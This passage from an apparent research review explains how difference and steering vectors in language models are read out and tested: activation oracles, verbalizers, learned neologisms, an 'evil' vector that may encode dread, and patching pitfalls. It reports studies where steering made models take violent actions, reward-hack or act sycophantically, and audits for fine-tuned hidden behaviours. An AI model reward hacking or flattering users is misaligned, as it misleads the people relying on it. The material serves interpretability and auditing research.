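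To find out why the autoencoder scored lowest, Blasi Núñez and colleagues read its descriptions. Most began with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". These labels appeared in nearly all the descriptions, while the subject of the fine-tuning appeared in only some, often in passing. The agent treated the recurring labels as the main finding and rarely mentioned the harmful behaviour in its answer.

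They attribute the labels to how the autoencoder was trained. This is plausible, since the supervised stage used summaries that listed whatever would help predict the next words, and genre helps with that. If so, part of the gap comes from how the agent reads the descriptions, not from a lack of information in them. Removing the labels and running the agent again would test this. Giving the agent descriptions for other fine-tuned models would also help, because labels that appear for all of them can't be specific to one.

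The methods also give the agent different kinds of evidence. The difference lens provides whole answers from a steered model, which show the behaviour in exaggerated form. The autoencoder provides descriptions of individual vectors, where risky and ordinary advice may both appear as "financial advice".

### Why narrow fine-tuning may be an easy case

Minder and colleagues argue that their own results come partly from how researchers make these test models. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its errors by adding the same "baking" vector to its hidden states on almost any text. The average difference over 10,000 unrelated texts would then reveal that vector.

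They tested this by projection. For an average difference $\bar\delta$, let $P$ be the matrix that projects a vector onto it. In the fine-tuned model, they replaced each hidden state with

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{orig}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{ft}}.$$

This change keeps the part of the fine-tuned state orthogonal to $\bar\delta$ and restores the original model's value along $\bar\delta$. If the model had overfitted, the change should make it worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting ordinary text.

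Both happened in a Qwen model and a Llama model trained on false facts. In a Gemma model, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse as expected, but predictions on ordinary text did not improve. As a control, the researchers used differences between random positions in the original model, since a completely random vector might lie in a direction the model hardly uses. These differences had little effect in Qwen and Llama but more in Gemma, where fine-tuning seems to have changed the hidden states so much that restoring any direction disrupted the model.

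Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten fine-tuning samples weakened them substantially, and with equal amounts no agent averaged above 2. However, mixing also made the Llama model learn the false facts less strongly, so a fainter difference vector may partly reflect a smaller change in the model.

Karvonen and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. They trained six models on an equal mix of harmful advice and ordinary chat, then gave the same kind of agent either the difference lens or an oracle's description of the difference. The agent averaged about 2 out of 5 with each. But only one of the six models showed substantial misalignment on unrelated questions, so a higher grade may not have been possible for the others. Mixing in ordinary chat also doesn't always hide the answer from an oracle. The Taboo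 models on which their oracle reached 21% were trained on 90% ordinary chat, though the test prompts asked for the secret word.

Broad training is harder to read. Ordinary chat training covers many subjects, and Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of it in the average differences it produced. When they compared a false-fact model with the base model from before chat training, the agent could still find the false facts about as well as before, so the narrow training had left a stronger mark than the much broader chat training that preceded it.

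Narrow fine-tuning shifts the hidden states in a similar way on almost any text, so researchers can average the shift over thousands of existing texts. To average the difference between two inputs in one model, such as "hot dog" minus "cold dog", they would have to write more pairs with the same contrast.

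## When the description does not match the vector

A fluent description of a difference vector can be wrong for several reasons. The contrast pairs may differ in a way the researcher did not intend, so the vector carries a different concept from the one they meant to isolate. The readout may add content that is not in the vector, as Pepper and colleagues' adapter did when it described a composer for a vector of zeros. Or the model may use a word differently from the person reading it, so the description fits the model's behaviour but misleads them. Better contrast pairs can fix the first problem but not the other two.

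### One label for two contrasts

*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* (2026) shows how easily a vector can include an unintended concept. The researchers made a vector for Qwen3.6-27B from 270 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same task, but one said that a script would verify the answer and the other said that a human would evaluate it. Adding the mean difference at layer 36 made the model more willing to take violent actions in test scenarios and more Machiavellian in personality tests.

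A commenter pointed out that the pairs vary two things at once. The script checks whether the answer is correct, while the human judges its overall quality. To separate who grades from what they reward, the commenter wrote four versions of 48 tasks, combining a machine (M) or human (H) grader with a correctness (C) or quality (Q) criterion. The automated-grader vector is then the sum of two others:

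$$MC - HQ = \tfrac12\big[(MC-HC)+(MQ-HQ)\big] + \tfrac12\big[(MC-MQ)+(HC-HQ)\big].$$

The first bracket changes only the grader, and the second changes only the criterion. The original vector had a cosine of 0.66 with the grader direction and 0.76 with the criterion direction, so "graded on correctness" describes it slightly better than "graded by a machine".

The commenter then made each direction orthogonal to the other and steered with the remainders. In a scenario where the model can let a person die, it took harmful actions in 56% of runs when the criterion remainder was subtracted and 78% when it was added. With the grader remainder, the rate was 72% either way. The pattern was reversed for reward hacking, meaning answers that score well under the grading rule at the expense of quality. The gap between subtracting and adding rose from 12 to 23 points with the grader remainder and fell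 from 18 to 15 with the criterion remainder. The commenter called the work rushed, but the results suggest that two effects the post attributed to one vector come from different parts of it.

This was hard to predict from the post's own readout. The Jacobian lens returned words about computers and robots at one end and words such as "thoughtful" and "warmly" at the other. The researchers thought the computer and robot words mostly reflected the nature of the grader. They also gave the tokens to another language model, Claude Fable 5.1, and asked it to predict the steering results. It did no better than when they told it only what the contrast pairs were.

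### Teaching the model a new word

A researcher can also give the model a word for a vector's effects and then ask the model about them. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained only that token's embedding. Each training example contained a question, a request such as "Give me a X answer", a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Gradient descent adjusted the embedding until the new word made the model prefer the response that shows the concept.

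They did this in Gemma-3-4B-IT for seven simple concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's ordinary behaviour and the training examples. The model could also describe what the words meant, although no training example contained a definition. It defined the word for wrong answers as a complete lack of understanding of the prompt.

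Hewitt and colleagues tested these descriptions by replacing the new word in the prompt with its description and measuring whether the model still behaved the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation. Longer descriptions, which Gemini 2.5 Flash had compiled from the model's answers to twelve questions, closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 25% for the first synonym the model offered.

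Some synonyms that a human would accept did not have the intended effect. For the word that meant long answers, the model gave "detailed", but asking for a detailed answer made the answers slightly shorter. For the word that meant single-sentence answers, it gave "lack", which seems to have nothing to do with length. Yet asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A researcher who read "lack" as a description of the vector would probably conclude that the vector was about something missing.

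Other synonyms may be leftovers from the starting point of training. The researchers started the words for flattery and for overuse of "like" from the embedding of "single". The model's synonyms for the flattery word included "unmatched" and "unique", and its synonyms for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". "Solitary" closed just 2% of the gap, but "unrivaled", another synonym for the flattery word, closed 25%, so it can't be only a leftover.

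A model influenced by a new word may also show the word's meaning without stating it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based the longer description of the "like" word partly on how often Gemma wrote "like" in its answers. So a summarizer can report the style of the answers as if it were their content.

### The "evil" vector

A 2026 study on LessWrong used learned words to check a difference vector. The researchers followed the method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors*. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer the same questions under prompts that called for evil or normal responses, and took the mean difference at layer 20. When they steered the model with this vector, a language model judge gave its answers an average evil score of 92.89 out of 100.

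When the researchers asked the steered model to explain what it was doing, its replies were rather incoherent. They therefore trained two new words, one using the evil answers the model had written when prompted as positive examples, and the other using the answers it had written when steered. The word trained on the prompted answers seemed to mean plain evil. For the word trained on the steered answers, the researchers asked many questions about it and had a language model summarize the replies. The main theme was existential dread, and evil was only a minor one.

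They also ran each set of answers through the unmodified model, recorded the activations, and took their dot product with the evil vector. Answers written with the dread-like word projected over two standard deviations more strongly than the steered answers. The answers written with that word also scored 80.21 for evil, so the word did not just make the model gloomy.

Next, they prompted the model to be "dreadful but not evil". When asked how to become powerful, it replied that the pursuit of power is a "grim mirage". The judge scored such answers only 18.71 for evil, but the evil vector separated them from normal text about as clearly as it separated the steered answers.

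The results for the other two traits were less clear. The model described the word for sycophancy mainly as warmth, and when the researchers asked for synonyms, it gave "crush", "smitten" and "head-over-heels". Prompting for "warm but not sycophantic" answers reduced the sycophancy score from 89.13 to 55.37 and kept the projection high. For hallucination, the description was closer to mysticism. Text with a mystical tone again projected strongly, but its hallucination score did not fall much. In some of these answers, the model corrected a false claim and then played along with it, for instance by imagining a meeting between John F. Kennedy and aliens. The judge counted this as hallucination, but the researchers were not sure they agreed.

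The pattern held across random seeds, traits and steering strengths, though only in this model. A new steering vector made from the steered answers did not reproduce it, so the effect depends on training a word, not just on using steered text. The researchers concluded that the vector is better described as a dread vector that leads to evil unless something stops it.

### What a high projection implies

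The projections support a weaker conclusion. Suppose that hidden states had one coordinate for evil and one for dread, and that the vector was $v = (0.8, 0.6)$, which is more evil than dread. Three kinds of answer would then project as follows:

$$(5,5)\cdot v = 7, \qquad (0,10)\cdot v = 6, \qquad (8,0)\cdot v = 6.4.$$

The first answer contains both evil and dread. The second is full of dread but contains no evil, yet its projection is nearly as high. This refutes the claim that the vector responds only to evil, but it doesn't show that dread contributes more to the projection than evil does.

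The researchers also wrote an equally detailed prompt for "evil but not dreadful" answers, and these stood out only slightly less than the "dreadful but not evil" ones. The argument that the vector isn't purely evil therefore also implies that it isn't purely dread. The researchers call the small difference mild evidence for dread. But a model trained to be harmless may write dread more wholeheartedly than evil, and the difference would then reflect how strongly each text expresses its theme.

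The researchers mention a further problem with comparing the dreadful answers to the original evil ones. A single detailed prompt produced the dreadful answers, while five rather plain prompts produced the evil ones. Their measure of separation is the gap between the two groups' averages, divided by the spread within the groups. A detailed prompt probably makes the answers more alike, which raises the measure even if the gap stays the same. For example, with a gap of 10, reducing the spread from 5 to 4 raises the measure from 2 to 2.5.

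One commenter on the study blamed the contrast set, arguing that its evil answers sounded "emo" or "dramatic", while actual evil people mostly talk like everyone else. If so, the vector may accurately represent theatrical villainy, which is what the prompts produced, and the mistake is in labeling it evil. The word from the prompted answers seemed to be just "evil", which might count against this explanation. But the model may simply associate "evil" with villains' speeches, which is not what the commenter means by the word.

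Another commenter thought the study's main lessons were how much unintended content steering vectors carry and how hard it is to train a word that the model describes faithfully. They also wondered how odd the data might look in the dimensions a single projection ignores. The worry about faithfulness is serious here because so many steps separate the vector from the word "dread": steered answers, a trained embedding, the model's replies about it, and a summary of those replies. If the new word makes the model write gloomily about everything, it will write gloomily about the word too, and the summarizer may mistake the tone for the definition, as Gemini may have done with "like". The projections of the "dreadful but not evil" answers avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model's account of the word.

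### Describing the activation or describing the text

Verbalizers have a different weakness. A verbalizer may recover the input text from an activation and then answer from its own knowledge, without describing anything the original model computed. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if a researcher can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

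They first repeated a common benchmark in which the input names something, such as a country, and the verbalizer has to give an attribute, such as its currency. They compared Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA with a baseline in which the same language model received the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the trained verbalizer and the text-only baseline both averaged 64% across six categories, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B, the baseline averaged 68%, the trained verbalizer 61%, and Patchscopes 27%. High scores on this benchmark therefore don't require privileged information.

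Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. An ordinary Llama model that read only the reconstruction averaged 64% across the same categories, again matching the trained verbalizer. This shows that reconstructing the text would be enough to reach the verbalizer's score, but it does not prove that the verbalizer does so internally.

For a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned a target model on biographies of invented people, which gave it information the verbalizer lacked. In one version, each person's country and tastes fitted stereotypes about their name. The trained verbalizer gave the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for the text-only baseline. When they shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target model, the verbalizer's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original stereotyped attributes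 more often than the shuffled ones. In a third version, with invented countries and foods, both verbalization methods scored zero on every attribute.

The zeros could also have occurred because the attributes were barely present in those hidden states. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues taught the verbalizer the invented facts as well, and its accuracy rose to between 15% and 33%, depending on the attribute. A linear probe on the target model's activations did about as well, at 18% to 38%. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would have been right at least 10% of the time. When even a probe does this poorly, we can't conclude much about verbalizers from their failure.

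The reverse experiment, in which the verbalizer knew the invented facts and the target model did not, is more convincing. The trained verbalizer named people's favourite foods correctly 45% of the time, although the activations could have supplied little more than the people's names. The study used 8-billion-parameter models and mostly question-and-answer tasks, and the researchers don't rule out that verbalization can be useful.

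Describing the difference between two prompts raises the same concern. Anyone who reads "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" can guess that one is about food and the other about an animal, so a verbalizer that reports this may tell us nothing new. The comparisons between fine-tuned and original models are less vulnerable to this problem, because neither the neutral text nor general knowledge reveals the secret word. Li and colleagues similarly recommend building tests from inputs to which the target model and the verbalizer respond differently.

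### Vague and invented answers

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the Activation Oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen3. They mostly gave an oracle the activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-32B as it reasoned through a problem, and asked the oracle what the model was uncertain about or whether the model was missing information.

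Of the oracle's answers, 49.4% were generic, such as that the model was uncertain about its calculations, which is true of almost any mathematics problem. More specific answers were often false. The answer for a problem about arranging plates in a circle mentioned arrangements of the letters in "BANANA", and the answer for a problem about melting ice cubes mentioned the eggs of two hens. The plates answer was right that the problem involved arrangements, but someone who didn't already know the problem couldn't tell which part of the answer was correct.

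Specific, correct answers can also be uninformative. More than half of the oracles' training consisted of predicting nearby words, so an oracle can often answer by restating those words. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion and designed three tests in which text inversion could not help.

In the first, the oracle had to identify the number Qwen was about to give as its answer to an arithmetic problem. It repeatedly returned 10 or 12, whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369. The researchers did not check whether the right number ranked high among the oracle's other candidates.

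In another test, Qwen changed its answer to suit a user's stated preference but didn't mention the preference in its reasoning. The oracle had to distinguish 10 prompts of this kind from 10 without the preference. Given the whole reply, it reached an AUC of 0.60, the probability that it ranks a random case of sycophancy above a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and with only 10 independent cases on each side, chance alone would typically shift the result by about 0.13. A probe reached 0.77, but on the examples it was trained on, so we can't tell how much better it really is.

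The last of the three is closest to a controlled difference between inputs. Jakkli and colleagues wrote pairs of problems in which one version lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They then took 54 neutral phrases from Qwen's reasoning on the complete problems and inserted them into its reasoning on the incomplete ones, so that the oracle was reading about identical words in different contexts. The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It wrongly reported missing information for 59% of the phrases from complete problems, and it never identified the missing fact, although the post's summary mentions one success. The test is weakened because nobody checked how much the activations at these phrases differed. Qwen may not have been representing the missing fact there, in which case the oracle could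 not have found it.

The researchers also asked the oracle why Qwen was about to change its mind in the middle of a solution. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed those that a language model could have guessed from the preceding text. In 15 cases, they then edited the earlier reasoning to give Qwen a different reason to reconsider, without changing the words at the reading position. The oracle changed its answer correctly in eight of these cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before that position.

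The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. They guessed the previous token of Qwen's reasoning with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for a language model given the same text. They could also detect weak steering. When the researchers added a small "pirate" vector, the text hardly changed, but the oracle mentioned the mysteries of the sea. A language model given only the output did not detect the change. This is encouraging for difference vectors because the concept was in the activations and not in the words. However, a steering vector adds the same direction at every position, so it is about as easy to find as the traces of narrow fine-tuning.

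Other researchers have since tried to improve the oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* trained them on text written by the target model and on questions that can't be answered from nearby words. It reports modest but statistically significant reductions in vagueness and hallucination. In a post about the same work, the researchers say the oracles became marginally more capable and substantially easier to use.

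*When activation oracles learn not to read* describes an almost opposite failure, in which a fine-tuned oracle can't name the concept it was trained on. A linear probe can still find the concept in the oracle's middle layers, but the later layers turn it into the wrong word. The oracle is usually confident when this happens. A concept's absence from a description is therefore weak evidence that the vector lacks it.

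### Controls for a description

The simplest control is to run the whole procedure on a vector that should mean nothing. A random vector of the same length will do, but it may lie in directions the model hardly uses, which makes it too easy to beat. A shuffled vector is a stricter comparison. The researcher takes the real pairs, reverses the sign of half of them at random, and averages:

$$d_{\text{shuffled}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \varepsilon_i\, d_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \pm1.$$

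Shuffling cancels whatever all the pairs have in common and leaves only their unrelated quirks. The shuffled vector is short, so it needs to be rescaled to the length of the real one. If a verbalizer describes shuffled vectors as fluently and specifically as the real vector, its fluency is not evidence that the label is right. Passing this test doesn't show that the label is right either, because shuffling also cancels any unintended concept the pairs share.

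One random vector is not enough as a control. In the commenter's experiments on automated grading, a random vector barely affected reward hacking or truthfulness, but at the higher steering strength the model leaked confidential information 94% of the time when the commenter subtracted the vector and 48% of the time when they added it. With 19 control vectors, a real vector has only a 5% chance of beating them all by luck. It also helps to compare against descriptions of other real vectors, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues did when they checked for each secret word in the readings of other models.

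Reversing the vector's sign tests whether a verbalizer uses the direction. If it gives the same description for $d$ and $-d$, the description is probably a default. For the logit and Jacobian lenses, reversing the sign only reverses the list, so it gives no more information than reading both ends of the list. The test also needs a contrast with two meaningful ends. The researchers who studied automated grading made another vector by contrasting prompts that mentioned a human grader with prompts that mentioned no grader. Towards the human grader, the Jacobian lens gave words such as "critic" and "best". In the other direction, it gave common Chinese tokens with no apparent connection, perhaps because "no grader" isn't a concept.

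Two further comparisons show where a description's content comes from. In one, a language model receives both prompts but no vector, and describes how they differ. The verbalizer could have inferred anything this model gets right from the text alone. In the other, the verbalizer receives its usual question without any activations, which shows what it would say without them. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' work, recommends this as a standard check. When they tried it on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle detected censorship in seven of nine answers without activations and in only five of nine with them. The oracle is a copy of Qwen, so it already contained the censored facts, and its training seems to have made it more likely to discuss them.

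None of these comparisons measures whether the description is correct. To test that, a researcher can set some pairs aside, obtain a description from the rest, and give the description to a judge who doesn't know the contrast. For each unseen pair, the judge uses the description to predict which text projects more strongly on the vector. A judge who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 pairs right. The judge should also make predictions from descriptions of unrelated vectors, because some texts may be easy to pick out with any description.

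New pairs of the same kind would not settle the argument about evil and dread, because the evil texts may all be dreadful as well, and either word would then pass. The judge needs texts in which the two vary separately, as in the commenter's four versions of the grading prompts. Blind raters could score each text for both qualities, and the researcher could then fit

$$\text{projection} = a\cdot\text{evil} + b\cdot\text{dread} + c$$

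to see how much each contributes. The LessWrong researchers already had text of roughly all four kinds (evil, dreadful, both and neither), but the trait scores they report for it measure only evil.

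## What a readout shows about what the network has learned

If a readout of the hot-dog difference is "food rather than animal", a researcher could take it as support for any of four claims about Phi-2. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | The state for "hot dog" is more like food and less like a pet than the state for "cold dog" | Components of the difference along food and pet directions made from other words |
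| Generality | The same direction separates food from animals in new sentences | Projections of examples that played no part in making the vector |
| Use | Phi-2 relies on the difference to choose its next word | A change to the hidden state that changes the output as predicted |
| Uniqueness | Phi-2 represents the distinction in this direction and no other | A thorough search for other directions that finds none |

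The description can't establish any of these by itself, because it comes from a single vector and a readout produces words even for meaningless vectors.

### A difference between two states

The vector $d$ is exactly the difference between the two states, so only its label is uncertain. A researcher can check the label using directions computed from other inputs. Tuomi's edibility and petness directions came from averages over other nouns, so the hot-dog difference's large components along them (+21 and −20 at layer 20) independently support the label.

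The whole difference had a length of about 68, so each component accounts for just under a tenth of its squared length. A correct label for one component can therefore leave most of the difference undescribed.

### A difference that holds for new examples

To test generality, a researcher can make a mean difference $\bar d$ from some pairs and project the difference for a new pair onto it. A positive result means that the new pair differs in the same direction. The original pairs are no use for this test, because each one is part of the mean:

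$$d_i\cdot\bar d = \frac{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}{N} + \frac1N\sum_{j\ne i} d_i\cdot d_j.$$

Suppose 20 pairs have unrelated differences of length $L$ in Phi-2's 2,560 dimensions. Each difference's dot product with the mean includes $0.05L^2$ from the difference itself and a contribution from the other 19 that is typically only about $0.004L^2$ in size. All 20 pairs would therefore project positively onto their mean despite being unrelated. A new pair isn't included in the mean, so its projection would be positive only half the time.

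*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested mean differences on new texts for 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that express it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses. The researchers subtracted one set's average hidden state from the other's, then scored about 72 new texts by projecting their hidden states onto the result. Some of the new texts were hard negatives, which use a related word in the wrong sense, such as a text about a financial bank for a concept about rivers.

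The mean difference reached an average AUC of 0.942, which is not significantly different from the 0.940 reached by a trained linear probe. Mean differences can therefore generalize very well.

However, a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.914, so much of the mean difference's success could come from vocabulary. The texts with the concept and the ordinary texts without it also came from different models, so writing style could help to separate them. The hard negatives reduce this problem because GPT-4o-mini wrote both them and the texts with the concept.

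The test is also harder when a concept is rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 texts without the concept, so only about 1% of the texts contained it. The mean difference's F1 score fell from 0.90–0.93 to 0.71–0.79, depending on the model and layer.

Methods that detect a concept about equally well can differ in how well they steer a model toward it. The researchers scored steered responses from 0 to 2 for how well they combined the concept, the user's instruction and fluent writing. The mean difference averaged 0.239 and the probe 0.098, although the two were almost equally good at detection. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Choosing sparse-autoencoder features by how well they detected each concept, instead of by their existing labels, raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

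### When directional agreement predicts steering

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for a property of the contrast pairs that would predict whether their mean difference steers a model successfully. The experiments used contrastive activation addition in Llama 2-7B-Chat, on 36 multiple-choice datasets about behaviour and personality. Adding the vector usually made the desired answer more likely on average, but made it less likely for about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

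One predictor was directional agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the mean difference:

$$a = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \cos(d_i,\bar d).$$

Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired. When differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, so their mean is shorter. If every difference has length $L$, then $a$ is exactly $\lVert\bar d\rVert/L$. In the datasets that were easiest to steer, individual differences were about twice as long as their mean, which corresponds to an agreement of about 0.5. In the hardest, they were more than four times as long, so the agreement was below 0.25, though still well above the 0.045 we would expect from 500 unrelated differences.

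A confound that appears in every pair raises agreement, so high agreement does not confirm a label. Braun found that adding instructions or worked examples to the contrast prompts made the pairs agree much more closely. With some of these prompts, a vector from ten pairs was almost the same as one from 500. Yet the new vectors didn't steer more reliably. This may be because the same instruction appears in every pair, so its wording contributes to every difference. The test questions also used the original format, without instructions, which may have favoured the original vectors.

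Braun also found that the positive and negative states separated clearly along the mean difference in datasets that were easy to steer, and overlapped heavily in the hardest ones. Linear classifiers separated even the hardest datasets with little or no overlap, but Braun tested them on the same 1,000 states used to train them. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate 1,000 points under almost any labelling, so their success doesn't show that the model represents those behaviours clearly.

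These are correlations across datasets. Braun suggests that agreement and successful steering may both result from the model representing some behaviours in a consistent linear way.

### A difference that the model uses

To show that a model uses a difference, a researcher has to change that difference and observe the output. Tuomi's injection test moved the cold-dog state at "was" along the edibility, petness and temperature directions, separately and together. The table gives, at four layers, the share of the probability on food and animal words that went to food words. That share was 0.00 without any change and 1.00 with the full difference.

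| Layer | Edibility | Petness | Temperature | Edibility and petness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Moving the state along the temperature direction had no effect, but a researcher with only the readout could reasonably have concluded that Phi-2 predicts food because the dog is hot. At layer 20, the temperature component was not much smaller than the other two, and the logit lens gave very clear words for its direction, including "steam", "boiling" and "hotter".

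The small numbers for edibility and petness are easy to misread, because a share close to 0 can hide a large change. The odds of food against animal are about 0.031 with edibility alone, 0.010 with petness alone and 49 with both. If each change multiplied the odds by a fixed factor, the starting odds would have to be

$$\frac{0.031\times0.010}{49}\approx 6\times10^{-6}.$$

That would round to the reported starting share of 0.00. The rounded figures therefore fit two explanations. The two changes might each have a large effect on the odds, with the effects adding up, or they might work only in combination.

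For the same reason, the zeros for temperature alone are weak evidence that it has no effect. The comparison at layer 16 is better evidence, because even a small change in the odds is visible when the share is near one half. There, adding temperature to the other two changes lowered the share from 0.55 to 0.48, reducing the odds by about a quarter. Temperature therefore had a small effect, opposite to what we would expect if heat suggested food.

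The test covers only the choice between food and animal words. Phi-2's most likely continuation for the cold dog is "shivering", and temperature may well affect that prediction. A claim that a model uses a difference should therefore specify which output the difference affects.

Tuomi also tested an injected direction on new examples, using four pairs of literal and metaphorical passages for the word "cold". Tuomi made the direction from three pairs and added it to a hidden state from the fourth. When the fourth passage was about a cold reception, "below" (as in "below freezing") entered the top three next tokens in all four versions of the test. Reversing the direction pushed literal passages towards words such as "tense" and "chilly". The direction therefore affected passages that Tuomi had not used to make it, though four pairs is a small sample.

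The same direction had a less expected effect in a passage about a heavy mood. At three times its original size, it made Phi-2 continue "The mood was" with "below zero". This suggests that the direction represents temperature, not literal meaning in general.

Successful steering does not settle a vector's label, however, as with the vector that raised evil scores but may also have represented dread.

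### Activation patching and its failures

Activation patching replaces part of the hidden state in one run with the corresponding part from another run. Patching a whole state tests where the model holds some information, and patching one direction tests which part of the state matters.

Tuomi traced the food meaning from "dog" to "was" by patching whole states. Replacing the state at "dog" with its cold-dog counterpart lowered the probability of food words from 0.16 to 0.02 at layer 8. Replacing the state at "was" lowered it to 0.06 at layer 12. Replacing the state at "hot" had little effect even at layer 2, where the probability was still 0.13. According to Tuomi, the first layer had already copied the word's information to "dog". "Hot" is the only word that differs between the prompts, so testing only that position would have made the difference seem almost irrelevant.

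Later layers can also hide the effect of replacing a state by compensating for the change. McGrath and colleagues described this problem, called self-repair, in 2023. If a later part of the network produces the answer only when an earlier part fails to, patching the earlier part does not change the output, even though the model normally uses that part.

Patching can also produce an effect unrelated to how the model normally works. Makelov and colleagues described one such case, the subspace illusion, in 2023. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the illusion as combining a part of the state that later layers ignore with a dormant part, which could affect the output but never varies across inputs.

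For example, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for food and −1 for animals, but later layers ignore it. The second controls the output, but is 0 for every natural input. A researcher patches an animal state, $(-1,0)$, along the direction $u=(1,1)/\sqrt2$, using the value from a food state, $(1,0)$. The components along $u$ are $-1/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,u$:

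$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1 and the output changes. The model never uses either coordinate to tell food from animals, but this change makes $u$ appear to carry the distinction that the model uses.

A plain difference between two natural states can't have a dormant component, because the dormant coordinate is the same in both. Making the difference orthogonal to another direction can introduce one, just as removing $(0.6,0.8)$ from $(1,0)$ gave the remainder a second coordinate. This could happen if the removed direction came from a trained classifier, since the classifier's weights can be nonzero on the dormant coordinate.

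Tuomi acknowledges that the injection test does not rule out the subspace illusion. The edibility and petness directions are differences between natural states, but those states come from other nouns, so the directions may include components that vary between a steak and a rock but not between a hot dog and a cold dog.

### States that never occur naturally

Even a plain mean difference can mislead, because adding it to a hidden state may produce a state unlike any that natural inputs produce. Grant and colleagues tested three kinds of intervention, one of which used mean differences, and found that all three measurably shifted hidden states away from their natural distribution. They stress that the shift does not necessarily make the results wrong, and they give a small example where it does.

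In the example, a network has to tell class A from class B. The natural states are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for B. Three hidden units process the state, and the network predicts A if their total output is positive. Each unit's output is zero unless its weighted input is positive. On natural inputs, the first or second unit is active for A, and none is active for B. The third unit, whose output is

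$$\max(0,\;h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4),$$

is never active.

The mean difference between the classes is $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$. Adding it to the first B state gives $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$. No natural state has a negative last coordinate. The first two units remain inactive, but the third now outputs 0.5, so the network predicts A. Adding the same vector to the second B state also changes the prediction to A, but through the first unit, which the network does use for natural A inputs. A researcher who looked only at the predictions would count both additions as successes.

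Grant and colleagues extend the example to show that an intervention can appear harmless in one context but change the prediction in another. They recommend testing an intervention in several contexts and reporting how far it moves the hidden states from their natural range. Checking which units become active would also have exposed the problem in this example, though this is much harder in a large model, where researchers don't know in advance which units matter.

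### The only representation of a concept

Suppose that adding a vector $v$ makes a model write more formally. The vector might then seem to be the model's representation of formality. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the model's outputs can't show this. For small changes, adding $v$ changes the output scores by about $Jv$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from the hidden state to those scores. If $J$ maps some vector $n$ to zero, then

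$$J(v+n)=Jv+Jn=Jv.$$

The vectors $v$ and $v+n$ therefore have the same first-order effect on the outputs. Adding any multiple of $n$, such as $100n$, also leaves this effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors share it, and they can point in very different directions from $v$.

The argument's scope depends on whether such an $n$ exists. A large vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so in principle $J$ might map no nonzero vector exactly to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice many directions have very little effect, so $v$ and $v+n$ have similar but not identical effects.

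$J$ also changes from prompt to prompt. If it is $(1,0)$ for one prompt and $(0,1)$ for another, each maps some direction to zero, but there is no nonzero vector that both map to zero. Two vectors might therefore be equivalent on every prompt a researcher has tried but not on the next one.

The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a mean difference vector $v$ for each of five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to each $v$. Automatic classifiers gave similar scores to texts steered with the original and altered vectors, with an average difference of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. But if $v$ is much longer than 1, the added vector hardly changes it, so similar scores would be unsurprising.

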